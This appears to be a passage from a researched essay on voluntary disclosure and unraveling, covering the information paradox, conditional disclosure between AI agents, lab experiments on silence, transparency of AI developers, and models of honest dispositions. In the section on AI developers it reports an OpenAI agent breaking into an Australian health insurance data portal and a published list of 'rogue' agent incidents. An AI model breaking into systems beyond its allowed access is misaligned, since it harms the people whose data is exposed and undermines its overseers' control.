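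The problem is sharpest when the product is information. *Raziel* (2018), a proposal for private programs on blockchains, quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's remark about information that "its value for the purchaser is not known until he knows the information", by which point he has it for free. This is called Arrow's information paradox. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) illustrates it with an American agent who offers to sell the KGB a list of US spies. The KGB won't pay until it has checked the list, and by then it no longer needs to. If sellers respond by hiding what they have, the best information leaves the market, as the good cars did in Akerlof's used-car market.

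An agent whose skill lies in its code faces the same paradox when a partner asks to inspect that code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that as AI systems become more capable, strategic reasons for secrecy, more than constraints on communication, will limit what they tell each other.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, use an example in which country 1 offers to divide a territory with country 2, and they fight if country 2 refuses. For illustration, suppose the territory is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Country 2 would win 80 percent of the time if its army is strong and 30 percent if it is weak, so a strong country 2 rejects anything under 70 and a weak one accepts 20. If country 1 thinks country 2 is probably weak, it offers 20. A strong country 2 then refuses, and the two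 sides lose a combined 20 by fighting.

Inspectors could verify whether country 2's army is strong. But they would also see where country 2 is vulnerable, and country 1 could use that knowledge to launch a sneak attack it would not otherwise risk. So country 2 refuses inspection, and unraveling fails even though inspection is free and completely reliable.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each side chooses a "device", such as a computer program, that can read the other side's device before acting. Country 2's device reveals country 2's secrets only if country 1's device will keep the peace and leave the weak point alone. Country 1's device keeps the peace only if country 2's device discloses. A strong country 2 might then get 75 and country 1 the remaining 25, whereas a war would give them 70 and 10.

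They prove a folk theorem, a result showing that a wide range of outcomes can occur in equilibrium. Here the range includes every feasible outcome in which each player expects at least as much as it could secure while the others did their best to punish it. The punishers share their information with each other but not with the offender. In earlier work without verifiable disclosure, an outcome also had to give nobody a reason to lie about their type. Verifiable disclosure removes that requirement, which allows efficient bargains that were previously impossible.

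The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Players must be able to bind themselves to their devices, read each other's devices, and prove their types to some players while withholding them from others. They also need a trusted source of random numbers and the same initial beliefs about how likely each type is. Even if all of this holds, the theorem shows only that good outcomes are possible, and the players still have to settle on one. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that no human institution or AI system of the time had the necessary abilities.

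Conditional disclosure can also lead to an endless loop, because each program's decision depends on the other's. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this with programs that have a small probability of cooperating unconditionally, so the chain of checks eventually ends. A cheat can exploit this, but if the probability is 1 percent, cheating gains at most about 2 percent of the highest payoff in the game.

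Sharing a program can reveal the secrets it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies read each other's full code and report only the agreed information. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

### Inspectors that forget

Schlegel and Sun extend this idea with an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories and leaves a record that it has done so. Two countries could send generals to inspect each other's bases, let them negotiate a settlement and then have them take the pill. The KGB could pay for the list of spies before reading it and get a refund only if its readers then forgot it. Software can forget in this way, though people can't, so Schlegel and Sun propose running AI inspectors in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a computer chip that keep even the machine's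 owner out and let outsiders check which program is running. They acknowledge that attackers have extracted secrets from such chips by studying the timing of operations and patterns of memory use.

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) describes a version for information markets, a research design called the "Information Bazaar". In it, a buyer's AI agent reads the information on offer and reliably forgets whatever it doesn't buy. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) objects that the agent may lack related facts the buyer knows. For example, an agent might pay for a warning that a supplier is about to fail without knowing that the buyer dropped that supplier last week.

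Forgetting can even help a monopolist. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a pharmacist sells the same product to the same customer on two consecutive days, and its value to the customer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. A pharmacist who remembers charges $30 on the first day and doubles the price on the second day if the customer buys. Knowing this, some customers refuse on the first day to hide how much they would pay, and the pharmacist earns $45 on average. A pharmacist who forgets charges $50 both days and earns $50 on average.

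But forgetting protects only what the inspector doesn't report. If an inspector tells a monopolist what a buyer would pay, the monopolist raises the price even if the inspector forgets everything else. Where agents refuse inspection mainly to protect secrets, an inspector that reliably forgets would probably increase the pressure on silent agents, because it would remove a legitimate reason to refuse.

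### Which exceptions would cheaper verification remove?

| Why silence can survive | Does cheaper verification remove it? |
|---|---|
| Proof costs too much | Yes, if the cost is that of verification itself. With evenly spread quality, halving the cost halves the share of silent agents. |
| Some agents have no evidence | Only if nearly everyone gets evidence, or outsiders can tell who has it. |
| Some agents refuse on principle | No, unless the objection is to how much an inspection exposes. |
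| Disclosure would start a price war | No. It ends if customers begin to assume the worst of silent firms. |
| The other side would take all the gains | No. The agent needs other partners to turn to. |
| The other side has only a few choices | No. The best agents gain nothing by proving more than they need to. |
| Inspection exposes a secret or a weak point | Not if it is merely cheaper. It must reveal only the relevant fact, or bind the other side not to misuse the rest. |

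## Do people and markets penalise silence in practice?

Most of the exceptions in the last section would hold even if everyone reasoned perfectly about silence, but real buyers may not. If buyers value every silent seller's item at the overall average, the best sellers have a reason to disclose but the worst do not, so unraveling stops partway. Experimenters can test how people interpret silence by making disclosure free and proof perfect, which removes most of the innocent reasons for keeping quiet.

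### Guessing a hidden number

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) designed a test that several later studies copy, in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. They ran it at Harvard with 324 people, mostly undergraduates. A computer gave one player, the sender, a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number truthfully or say nothing, and another player, the receiver, then guessed it. The receiver earned more for a closer guess, and the sender earned more for a higher one. Everyone played 45 rounds with changing, anonymous partners. In theory, senders report every number except perhaps a 1, and receivers take silence to mean 1.

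Senders with a 4 or a 5 reported it more than 90 percent of the time, and those with a 3 did so more than 80 percent of the time. The rate fell to 44.5 percent for a 2 and 11 percent for a 1. In the groups that kept the same roles and got no feedback, the hidden numbers averaged 1.73, while receivers' guesses averaged 2.24.

These receivers did penalise silence, but only about 60 percent as much as they should have. A number drawn at random averages 3, and they marked silent senders down by 0.76, to 2.24, when the correct markdown was 1.27. A sender with a 1 or a 2 therefore gains by hiding it, while a sender with a 3 loses.

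Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they thought the others had done. In the same groups, senders estimated that receivers' average guess after silence was 2.27, which was almost exactly right. Receivers thought that senders reported a 2 only 27 percent of the time, when the true figure was 42 percent. Receivers who believe that many senders with decent numbers stay silent will guess too high when a sender reports nothing. Receivers also differed more than the average suggests, since most were close to either fully skeptical or fully naive.

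Multiplying the payoffs by ten didn't help receivers, who still lost about the same share of their possible earnings. Their guesses also stayed as high after they saw how often everyone had reported each number. Telling the players the true number after every round did help. In the last 15 rounds with this feedback, receivers' guesses about hidden numbers averaged 1.50, close to the true average of 1.46, so they marked down silence by nearly the right amount. Senders increasingly disclosed all but the worst numbers.

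Few markets provide feedback like this. Jin and colleagues point out that people quickly learn whether a cereal is crunchy, but not how clean a restaurant's kitchen is. Cheating is especially hard to learn from, because the victims of a successful cheat often never find out. They don't learn what the cheat's silence meant, so the public doesn't learn to suspect people who withhold information.

### Advice, a familiar setting and rivals

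Several researchers have since changed one feature of this game at a time, always without feedback. *Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019) tested 303 people at the University of Nottingham, and *Disclosure of information under competition* (Sheth, 2019) tested another 173 there. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) tested 120 students at the University of Maryland. In the table, columns 1 to 5 give the percentage of senders who disclosed each number.

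| Version of the game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average hidden number | Average guess after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, same roles, no feedback | 11 | 42 | 82 | 95 | 97 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| Harvard, changing roles, feedback | 11 | 50 | 85 | 96 | 95 | 1.68 | 1.90 |
| Nottingham, two receivers | 8 | 27 | 63 | 84 | 90 | 1.96 | 2.26 |
| Nottingham, two receivers who can chat | 7 | 33 | 69 | 84 | 87 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
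| Nottingham, restaurant setting | 3 | 32 | 63 | 93 | 95 | 1.82 | 2.19 |
| Nottingham, one sender | 7 | 25 | 71 | 91 | 97 | 1.85 | 2.29 |
| Nottingham, two rival senders | 9 | 41 | 85 | 98 | 98 | 1.62 | 2.23 |
| Maryland, one number | 6 | 29 | 73 | 92 | 95 | 1.79 | 2.25 |
| Maryland, two numbers | 16 | 51 | 77 | 91 | 93 | 1.87 | 2.58 |

The pattern is remarkably stable. In every version the average guess is below 3 and above the truth.

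Montero and Sheth suspected that people might reason better with help or in a familiar setting. In one version, two receivers could chat for up to a minute before each made a guess. They used the chat in 44 percent of rounds, and their guesses hardly changed. Another version presented the sender as a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a hygiene rating card, modelled on the official one that British diners know. Restaurants must display the official card in Wales and Northern Ireland but not in England. The restaurant setting made no significant difference to the guesses either.

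Senders make mistakes too, and some evidently stay silent even when it costs them money. In the basic Nottingham version, over a third of those who held a 3 kept quiet, although receivers who saw silence guessed only 2.26 on average. *Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2015) studies senders alone, in an experiment where workers could pay to reveal their productivity and a computer played the employer. Many workers revealed it, but fewer than theory predicts, and less productive workers in particular held back. Jin and colleagues note that a naive receiver can't be the reason, because the computer followed a fixed rule. Workers also revealed less when the experimenters described the hidden fact as their health.

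Sheth tested whether competition between senders makes up for receivers' weak reasoning. Each receiver saw two senders, guessed both their numbers and named a preferred sender, who had a 75 percent chance of being the only one paid that round. Senders disclosed a 2 in 41 percent of cases, up from 25 percent without a rival, and a 3 in 85 percent, up from 71 percent. Receivers were no better at guessing a silent sender's number, but they preferred senders who disclosed. When one sender showed a 2 and the other said nothing, receivers chose the 2 in 74 of 78 rounds, even though their average guess for a silent sender was above 2.

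Buterin's argument depends on this kind of penalty, where a closed agent loses partners whether or not anyone works out what it is hiding. But Sheth's receivers earned money for accurate guesses, so a proven 2 was worth as much to them as a proven 5. A car buyer wants a good car as well as an accurate description, and might well choose a silent seller over one who has proved that the car is poor. The result should apply best to customers who care a lot about avoiding surprises, such as an insurer or a manufacturer choosing a supplier of critical parts.

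### Showing only the good part

Most agents have more than one thing to disclose. Farina and Leccese gave each sender two numbers and let them show both, one or neither. They expected receivers who saw one number and one blank to realise that the blank hid a bad number.

Senders expected the same. They predicted an average guess of 1.97 if they showed nothing, and 1.75 for the hidden number if they showed only the other one. As a result, they revealed 33.4 percent of 1s and 2s, up from 16.5 percent. But receivers did not become more skeptical. They guessed 2.58 for hidden numbers, compared with 2.25 in the version with one number, so senders did not face the penalty they feared. They got no feedback, so they could not learn this. In a real market, they might eventually notice that silence did them little harm and go back to it.

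In 37 percent of rounds, senders showed one number and hid the other, which was nearly always lower or equal. Such selective disclosure lets a dishonest agent look open, and it may matter more than outright silence. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which senders chose what to show from a larger pool of evidence, and concluded that picking favourable evidence often distorts communication more than withholding evidence does. They also found some "deception averse" senders, who revealed more than the theory predicts and were somewhat more honest than their incentives required.

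Outside information can also protect a silent agent. In Chen and Jin (2026), *When Public Signals Backfire*, everyone sees a signal related to the sender's private information. For example, a restaurant might have excellent customer reviews that are only weakly related to its hygiene. Partly naive diners let the reviews influence what they infer from a missing hygiene grade, so the restaurant has less reason to post one. In the experiment, senders disclosed less as the public signal became more favourable, and receivers' guesses after silence moved toward the signal. Receivers could end up knowing less than if there had been no signal. The loss was greatest when the signal was moderately informative, because a useless signal doesn't change anyone's mind and a very accurate one makes disclosure unnecessary. A good reputation in one area can therefore reduce the pressure on an agent to disclose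 information about another.

### When the secret is one's own conduct

In all these games, a computer assigns the sender a number. An agent that wants to prove its honesty has to disclose how it has behaved, and people seem to treat silence about behaviour differently from silence about an assigned number.

Kirchsteiger, Lenaerts and Suchon (2024), in *Voluntary versus mandatory information disclosure in the sequential prisoner’s dilemma*, ran 25 sessions with 386 people in Brussels and Lille. Participants played an optional prisoner's dilemma in pairs. The first player could cooperate, defect or decline to play. If she played, the second player then chose whether to cooperate or defect. He always earned more by defecting, so she took a risk if she cooperated. Each person played 30 rounds in the same role, with partners who changed at random.

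The second player has a record. In each round he states in advance what he would do if the first player cooperated and if she defected, so his record doesn't depend on which partners he met. In some sessions the first player always saw this record before deciding, and in others the second player chose whether to show it. The experimenters also ran both versions with a 10 percent chance that a record would fail to reach the first player.

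| Records | Both players cooperate | First player cooperates | Second player returns cooperation | Second player discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 28.9% | 35.8% | – |
| Compulsory | 26.4% | 42.0% | 53.3% | – |
| Voluntary | 23.6% | 36.7% | 53.0% | 61.9% |
| Compulsory, some lost | 15.7% | 32.6% | 36.5% | – |
| Voluntary, some lost | 21.3% | 33.4% | 47.3% | 55.6% |

Voluntary records did about as well as compulsory ones. Second players with better records were more likely to show them, and first players distrusted those who didn't. Across the two voluntary versions, first players cooperated 46 percent of the time when they saw a record and 19 percent when they saw none. In the compulsory versions, where a missing record was never the second player's choice, the figures were 37 and 27 percent. So people reacted much more strongly to the decision to hide than to the lack of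 information. They did so from the first rounds, while receivers at Harvard needed long training.

If anything, first players were too harsh on silent second players, who would have returned cooperation 35 percent of the time in the voluntary version without lost records. First players cooperated with only 19 percent of them, compared with 28 percent of second players whose visible records were similarly poor. The gap narrowed in later rounds, and Kirchsteiger and colleagues judge the skepticism about right overall.

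Kirchsteiger and colleagues wondered whether the difference from the number game arose because a betrayal stays on a person's record for good, so they ran two more versions with 162 people in which the record showed only the second player's latest choice. Both players cooperated in 23.2 percent of rounds with compulsory records and in 19.0 percent with voluntary ones. Kirchsteiger and colleagues suggest that people may value a good record for its own sake, as a sign to themselves and others that they are decent. They cite a 2022 experiment by Harrs and colleagues in which producers chose how much to give to charity, and voluntary disclosure again worked as well as compulsory disclosure.

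A simpler possible explanation is that this game requires less arithmetic. A receiver in the number game has to estimate how bad the silent senders are on average, while the first player in this game only has to decide whether someone who hides his past is worth the risk, and a rough suspicion is enough for that. The two explanations have not been tested against each other.

"As well as" is also only approximate, because the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points and could easily have missed a smaller one. Voluntary disclosure was three or four points behind whenever records always got through, and about six points ahead when some were lost.

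Most of the benefit probably came from incentives. The experimenters assigned people to the versions, so there is little reason to think the versions with records had more decent people in them. People in those versions behaved better because future partners might see what they did. An opportunist would do the same, so good behaviour under such a system is weak evidence of good character.

Refusing to play may matter less than Buterin's argument implies. During the pandemic, Kirchsteiger and colleagues ran an online version where the first player couldn't decline. Both players cooperated in 15 percent of rounds without records, 24 percent with compulsory records and 22 percent with voluntary ones. This is weak evidence, because only 9 of the 17 groups finished. The first player could also still protect herself from a partner she didn't trust by defecting.

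Choosing one's partners matters more when both sides move at once. Kamei's *Voluntary Disclosure of Information and Cooperation in Simultaneous-Move Economic Interactions* found that people who disclosed earned more than those who didn't if the experimenter matched them with others who disclosed, but that others exploited them when matching was random. An open agent gains little from openness if it can't choose its partners, so Buterin's circle of trust would need a way to keep closed agents out.

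### Labels, health plans, rankings and grades

Sellers in real markets also disclose selectively, though it is harder to tell why. They may face disclosure costs or have other reasons for silence, and researchers seldom observe what customers believe.

Some of the best evidence on customers comes from sales of salad dressing. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied supermarket sales before and after a US law made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label, while most of the fattier ones didn't. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once the fat content was on the label, which should not have happened if shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles. At least some shoppers had not been suspicious enough of a missing label, just as receivers in the laboratory were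 not suspicious enough of silence.

Film audiences make a similar mistake. Jin and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, which found that studios tend to withhold weaker films from critics until release and that audiences don't fully infer lower quality from this. Experience may help where the same investors keep returning. Farina and Leccese mention research by Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos, who found that streetcar companies in the 1890s disclosed more as learning took place.

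Competition affected health plans differently from the senders in Sheth's experiment. In *Competition and Disclosure Incentives*, Jin (2005) studied American health maintenance organisations, insurers that provide care through their own networks of doctors. They could volunteer data on the quality of their care, and many didn't. Plans used disclosure to set themselves apart from rivals, and they had less incentive to disclose in highly competitive markets. This fits Hotz and Xiao's model, in which a firm withholds information to avoid a price war. Sheth's senders couldn't cut prices, which is one of the main ways real firms compete.

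The best agents sometimes stay silent. In *Strategic disclosure*, Luca and Smith (2015) looked at which rankings 240 business schools displayed on their websites. Mid-ranked schools were the most likely to display theirs, and top schools were the least likely. Most schools that displayed a ranking made it sound better by being less precise. For example, a school ranked 48th might call itself "top 50". Economists call the top schools' behaviour countersignaling, which means showing confidence by not bothering to prove what weaker rivals feel they must. A famous school loses little by staying silent, since applicants can look up its ranking anyway.

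Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced voluntary hygiene grades for restaurants in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2018) reports that restaurants agreed to have the grade posted online after only 58 percent of inspections. Restaurants with poor results were generally less likely to disclose, but among those with an A, the cleanest disclosed less often than those that had barely earned it. Bederson and colleagues think the best explanation is countersignaling, in which the best stay silent to set themselves apart from the merely good. If so, a diner who avoided every restaurant without a posted grade would have missed some of the cleanest.

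None of these markets shows complete unraveling. Pressure to disclose also seems strongest on agents in the middle, who have something good to show but no established reputation. An agent that everyone already trusts loses less by declining inspection than an unknown one does.

### What AI developers disclose about themselves

The companies that build large AI models are a current test of whether people and markets penalise silence. They know far more than their customers about how they train their models and what goes wrong with them, and most of what they publish about this has been voluntary.

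*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored ten developers on 100 indicators of what they make public, including the sources of their training data, the computing power they use and the effects of their models after release. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked developers to submit reports, and many revealed information they had not published before. The average for 14 developers rose to 58.

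The average score then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Part of the fall may reflect new indicators and the addition of companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the years are not strictly comparable. But unraveling should push disclosure up over time, and these scores show no such trend. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index suggests that the large developers with middling scores do enough to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little incentive to lead.

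Customers don't seem to have punished the silent companies much. IBM's openness has not made its models the most widely used, and xAI attracted users without a high score. One likely reason is that customers can quickly judge how well a model writes or programs by trying it, but this tells them almost nothing about where the training data came from. Chen and Jin's result may also apply, since an impressive product could lead people to think well of whatever its maker doesn't disclose. Much of the undisclosed information also concerns harm to third parties, such as writers whose work a company used without permission, and customers have little personal reason to punish such harm.

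Reports of incidents are harder to interpret than index scores. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) says that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved. A developer that has published none may have had no incidents, not looked for them or kept quiet, and outsiders usually can't tell which. This resembles Dye's case of managers who may have no news to report. Naive readers would assume that the developer with no published cases is safer. As long as many readers are naive, a company that publishes its failures risks looking worse than one that hides them.

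Companies can also disclose incidents late. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health insurance data portal in June, and the government did not hear of it until September. A company that chooses when to disclose can wait until it has fixed the problem or until someone else is about to reveal it. A published list of incidents is therefore better evidence of openness if outsiders know how soon the company reported each one and what it left out.

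Governments have recently put more direct pressure on developers. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The deadline follows from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September.

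The commitments are legally voluntary, but they are poor evidence that the market penalises silence. If customers were driving the change, the best companies would probably have hired auditors first, and others would have followed one by one. Instead, six companies accepted the same deadline together, at a government's request. None of them stands out by complying, and a company might agree mainly to avoid stricter rules or to stay on good terms with a powerful customer.

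Customer pressure would look different. Business buyers would ask for audit reports before signing contracts, and developers without them would lose sales or have to cut their prices. The accord could help start this, because once the largest developers have auditors, a smaller one without an auditor will be easier to notice. Even then, customers could judge developers only on the findings they see, and a company that has hired an auditor may still disclose only the favourable ones.

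## Can an honest disposition earn more than a dishonest one?

A clean audit doesn't prove how an agent will behave next. Honest agents could still prosper if outsiders can sometimes detect an agent's disposition and act on it. The economists David Friedman and Robert Frank and the philosopher David Gauthier each developed a version of this idea, and their versions imply different outcomes for opportunists.

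### Why pretending is hard

In *The Rational Bully*, Friedman asks why many people won't steal even when they are certain that nobody is watching. His answer starts with hiring. Suppose a dishonest worker steals goods worth $100 to the employer and sells them for $50, and the employer spends $20 on keeping watch. The dishonesty costs the employer $120 but brings the worker only $50. If employers could see who was honest, they would pay an honest worker an honesty premium of up to $120, and any premium over $50 would leave the worker better off than stealing.

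Employers can't see honesty that clearly, but Friedman, like Buterin, thinks that people reveal some of what goes on inside them, as if their preferences were written on their foreheads "with a somewhat blurry crayon". A thief who wants to seem honest has to work out when it is safe to steal while also working out how the honest man he is pretending to be would look and sound. Most people are bad at this, so the easiest way for them to seem honest is to be honest.

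Being a bad liar can be an advantage. Friedman points out that evolution could have given humans blank faces, but nobody would want to do business with someone who had one, or marry them. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, makes the same point about blushing. A blush may expose a lie, but people who need someone they can trust will prefer a person known to blush.

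Friedman's argument applies only to voluntary dealings. Where a distant planner assigns jobs and sets wages, a dishonest worker gets the same job and pay as an honest one and can also steal. Friedman therefore predicts that market societies will have nicer people than centrally planned or traditional ones, though he offers no data. Like Buterin's, the mechanism he describes does little to protect outsiders. Members of a price-fixing ring have good reason to be honest with one another while they overcharge everyone else.

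For honesty to spread, the premium it earns must also increase the number of honest people. Friedman suggests that people may train themselves into good habits, that parents may raise honest children because honesty pays, or that honesty may be partly heritable. Training oneself is a response to an incentive, whereas selection would require honesty to be inherited through genes or upbringing.

### Why opportunists survive

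If everyone were honest, employers would stop checking. Friedman notes that a moderately competent liar could then collect the honesty premium and steal too. Frank models the consequences. Suppose two cooperators who meet get 4 each, two opportunists who meet get 2 each, and an opportunist who meets a cooperator gets 6 and leaves the cooperator with nothing.

If nobody can tell cooperators from opportunists, they meet at random. When a share *h* of the population cooperates, a cooperator averages 4*h* and an opportunist averages 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*) = 2 + 4*h*. The opportunist is always 2 ahead, so cooperators die out. If everyone can tell them apart for free, cooperators deal only with each other and get 4, while opportunists get 2 and die out.

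If a cooperator can pay 1 to scrutinise possible partners and be sure of finding another cooperator, she keeps 3, however many opportunists there are.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator who scrutinises | Cooperator who doesn't | Opportunist, if all cooperators scrutinise | Opportunist, if none do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 75% | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 90% | 3 | 3.6 | 2 | 5.6 |

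Scrutiny is worthwhile for cooperators only while 4*h* is less than 3, which means while they make up less than 75 percent of the population. Below that level, they scrutinise and earn 3 to the opportunists' 2, so their share grows. Above it, they stop scrutinising and opportunists do better, so the cooperators' share falls. The population therefore settles at three cooperators to one opportunist.

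That mixture lasts only if both kinds earn the same. This happens if some cooperators are careless and an opportunist finds one of them in a quarter of its dealings. The opportunist earns 6 in those dealings and 2 in the rest, for an average of 3, which is what cooperators earn. Honesty can therefore be widespread because it is profitable, even though a researcher who compared incomes once the population had settled would find that honest people earned no more than cheats.

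Opportunists become rarer as the cost of scrutiny falls. If scrutiny costs *c*, the share of opportunists settles at *c*/4, so a cost of 0.4 leaves 10 percent. Frank's *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* draws the same connection between the cost of detecting character and the proportion of defectors. But selection never removes all opportunists while scrutiny costs anything, because honest people stop paying for it when opportunists become rare enough.

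This result depends on cooperators being able to find another partner. If a cooperator who identifies an opportunist cannot leave, she can only defect in return, which earns her 2, minus 1 for the scrutiny. When cooperators make up less than half the population, those who scrutinise earn less on average than opportunists do. When they make up more than half, cooperators earn more by not scrutinising, which lets opportunists exploit them. Opportunists eventually take over. Kamei's experiment also suggests that partner choice matters, since open players did well among themselves but badly when matched at random.

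### How many honest partners does honesty need?

Gauthier wanted to show that even a purely self-interested person has reason to become moral. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement* argues that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally toward people who share it, because this brings the best results one can practically get from dealing with them. Once one has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Gauthier calls such a person a constrained maximiser, a kind of conditional cooperator. The alternative is a straightforward maximiser, or opportunist.

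Gauthier assumes that people are translucent, meaning others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Suppose an exploiter gets 1, two cooperators get 2/3 each, two defectors get 1/3 each, and a victim gets 0. Let *r* be the share of conditional cooperators in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate when they meet, and *q* the chance that an opportunist exploits a conditional cooperator it meets. In all other meetings, both defect and get 1/3.

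A conditional cooperator gains an extra 1/3 when she and another one recognise each other, and loses 1/3 when an opportunist fools her. On average she gets

1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3

An opportunist gains an extra 2/3 whenever it fools a conditional cooperator, and so averages

1/3 + 2*rq*/3

The conditional cooperator does better if *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*. Moving the terms in *q* to one side gives *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*, and dividing by *rq* gives

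*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*

To earn more than opportunists, conditional cooperators must be more likely to recognise one another when they meet (*p*) than to be exploited by an opportunist they meet (*q*). How much more likely depends on their share of the population (*r*). If they are half the population, *p* must be more than three times *q*. If they are a tenth, *p* must be more than eleven times *q*, because they seldom meet one another and often meet opportunists who might exploit them. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a ratio of 4. With *r* at 0.5, conditional cooperators average 0.43 and opportunists 0.40. With *r* at 0.1, conditional cooperators average 0.30 and opportunists 0.35.

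These numbers produce a tipping point when a third of the population is honest. Below that share, honest agents decline, and above it they increase until no opportunists are left. In Frank's model, by contrast, honest agents gain when they are scarce and lose ground when they are common. The models differ because Gauthier's people take whatever partner they meet and always read everyone equally well, whereas Frank's can search for a partner and become careless about reading others.

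Real populations probably have some of both features. Frank's fixed fee understates the cost of finding a partner when cooperators are rare. If only one person in ten is honest, finding an honest partner takes ten inspections on average. If each inspection costs 0.2 in Frank's game, a cooperator who keeps searching earns 4 − 0.2/*h*, where *h* is the share of cooperators in the population. That beats the opportunists' 2 only if *h* is more than 10 percent, so selection would not favour honesty below that share. Above it, honesty spreads until cooperators reach about 95 percent, when scrutiny stops being worth its cost, so some opportunists would still survive.

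*The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (2026) models how cooperators might gain such a foothold. Everyone in the model carries a visible marker, and cooperators help only those whose marker matches their own. Cooperation evolves more easily when the model is extended to several markers. Defectors can carry the same markers as cooperators, so the markers don't reveal honesty. The markers favor cooperation only when cooperators resemble each other more often than they resemble defectors, as might happen in a small community founded by honest people.

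Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument works only for one person entering a population of people who follow fixed rules. The calculation takes *r* as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition at once, *r* depends on what they choose. If they all expect the others to be opportunists, none has a reason to be anything else. This is a serious problem for Gauthier, who wanted to derive morality from rational choice, but less serious for an account based on selection, where the rest of the population already has dispositions.

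### How well can people read each other?

Gauthier's *p* and *q* both depend on how well people judge character. Suppose each player judges correctly with the same probability, *a*, whether or not the other player is honest. One conditional cooperator may then trust another who wrongly distrusts her. Franssen added this case to Gauthier's calculation. It gives one player 1 and the other 0, an average of 1/2, which is more than the 1/3 each gets from mutual defection. When this case is included, the condition becomes *a*/(1 − *a*) > 1 + 1/*r*.

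| Share of conditional cooperators | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 68% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 99% |

People fall well short of this when they judge whether a stranger is lying. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review of deception experiments found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With that accuracy and these payoffs, honesty would lose at any value of *r*.

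This doesn't settle the matter, because the accuracy needed depends on what cooperation is worth. In Gauthier's game, a player who cooperates gives up 1/3 and the partner gains 2/3, only twice as much. If the partner gained ten times what the player gave up, 55 percent accuracy would be enough in a population that was half honest, and 68 percent would be enough if only a tenth were. Weak judgement of character might therefore support honesty in a joint venture with large gains but not in a sale with a thin margin. In the deception experiments, people also usually judge single statements by strangers. An employer who watches someone for a month has far more evidence, though by then concern for reputation may explain some of the person's honesty.

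Some experiments directly test whether people can judge others' dispositions. In 1993 Frank, Gilovich and Regan let strangers talk for half an hour before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and found that they predicted each other's choices better than chance. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) cites a later experiment by van Leeuwen and colleagues, in which participants saw only photographs of bargaining-game players, taken before the game, and guessed better than chance which players had rejected an unfair offer. But rejecting an unfair offer shows a readiness to punish at one's own expense, which a dishonest person may also have.

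People may also behave honestly because they overestimate how easily others can read them. Capraro and Halpern (2016) model players who think that a decision to defect may be visible to others, for instance because a partner may sense their guilt. In Frank's game, a player who expects his partner to cooperate gets 4 by cooperating. If he thinks the partner has an even chance of noticing a plan to defect and defecting too, then defecting brings him 6 half the time and 2 half the time, which also averages 4. If he thinks discovery is any more likely than that, even an opportunist cooperates, though he would stop once he learned that nobody could read him.

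Being easy to read may result from trust as well as create it. According to a summary of her objections to Gauthier in the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), the philosopher Celeste Friend argues that people often become more translucent as others gain their trust. This makes the foothold problem worse, since strangers would have to cooperate before they could read each other well enough to know whether they should.

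### Mimics

An opportunist who can pass for honest gets the benefits of trust without having to behave honestly. The economist Jason Collins raises this problem in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (2012), a review of Frank's 1988 book, which argued that emotions are reliable signals because they are hard to fake. Collins accepts that faking carries some disadvantage but suspects that it is small, and he observes that many psychopaths appear trustworthy. He adds that if cheats fail because others soon find them out, then reputation is protecting people, and emotional signals matter less than Frank thought.

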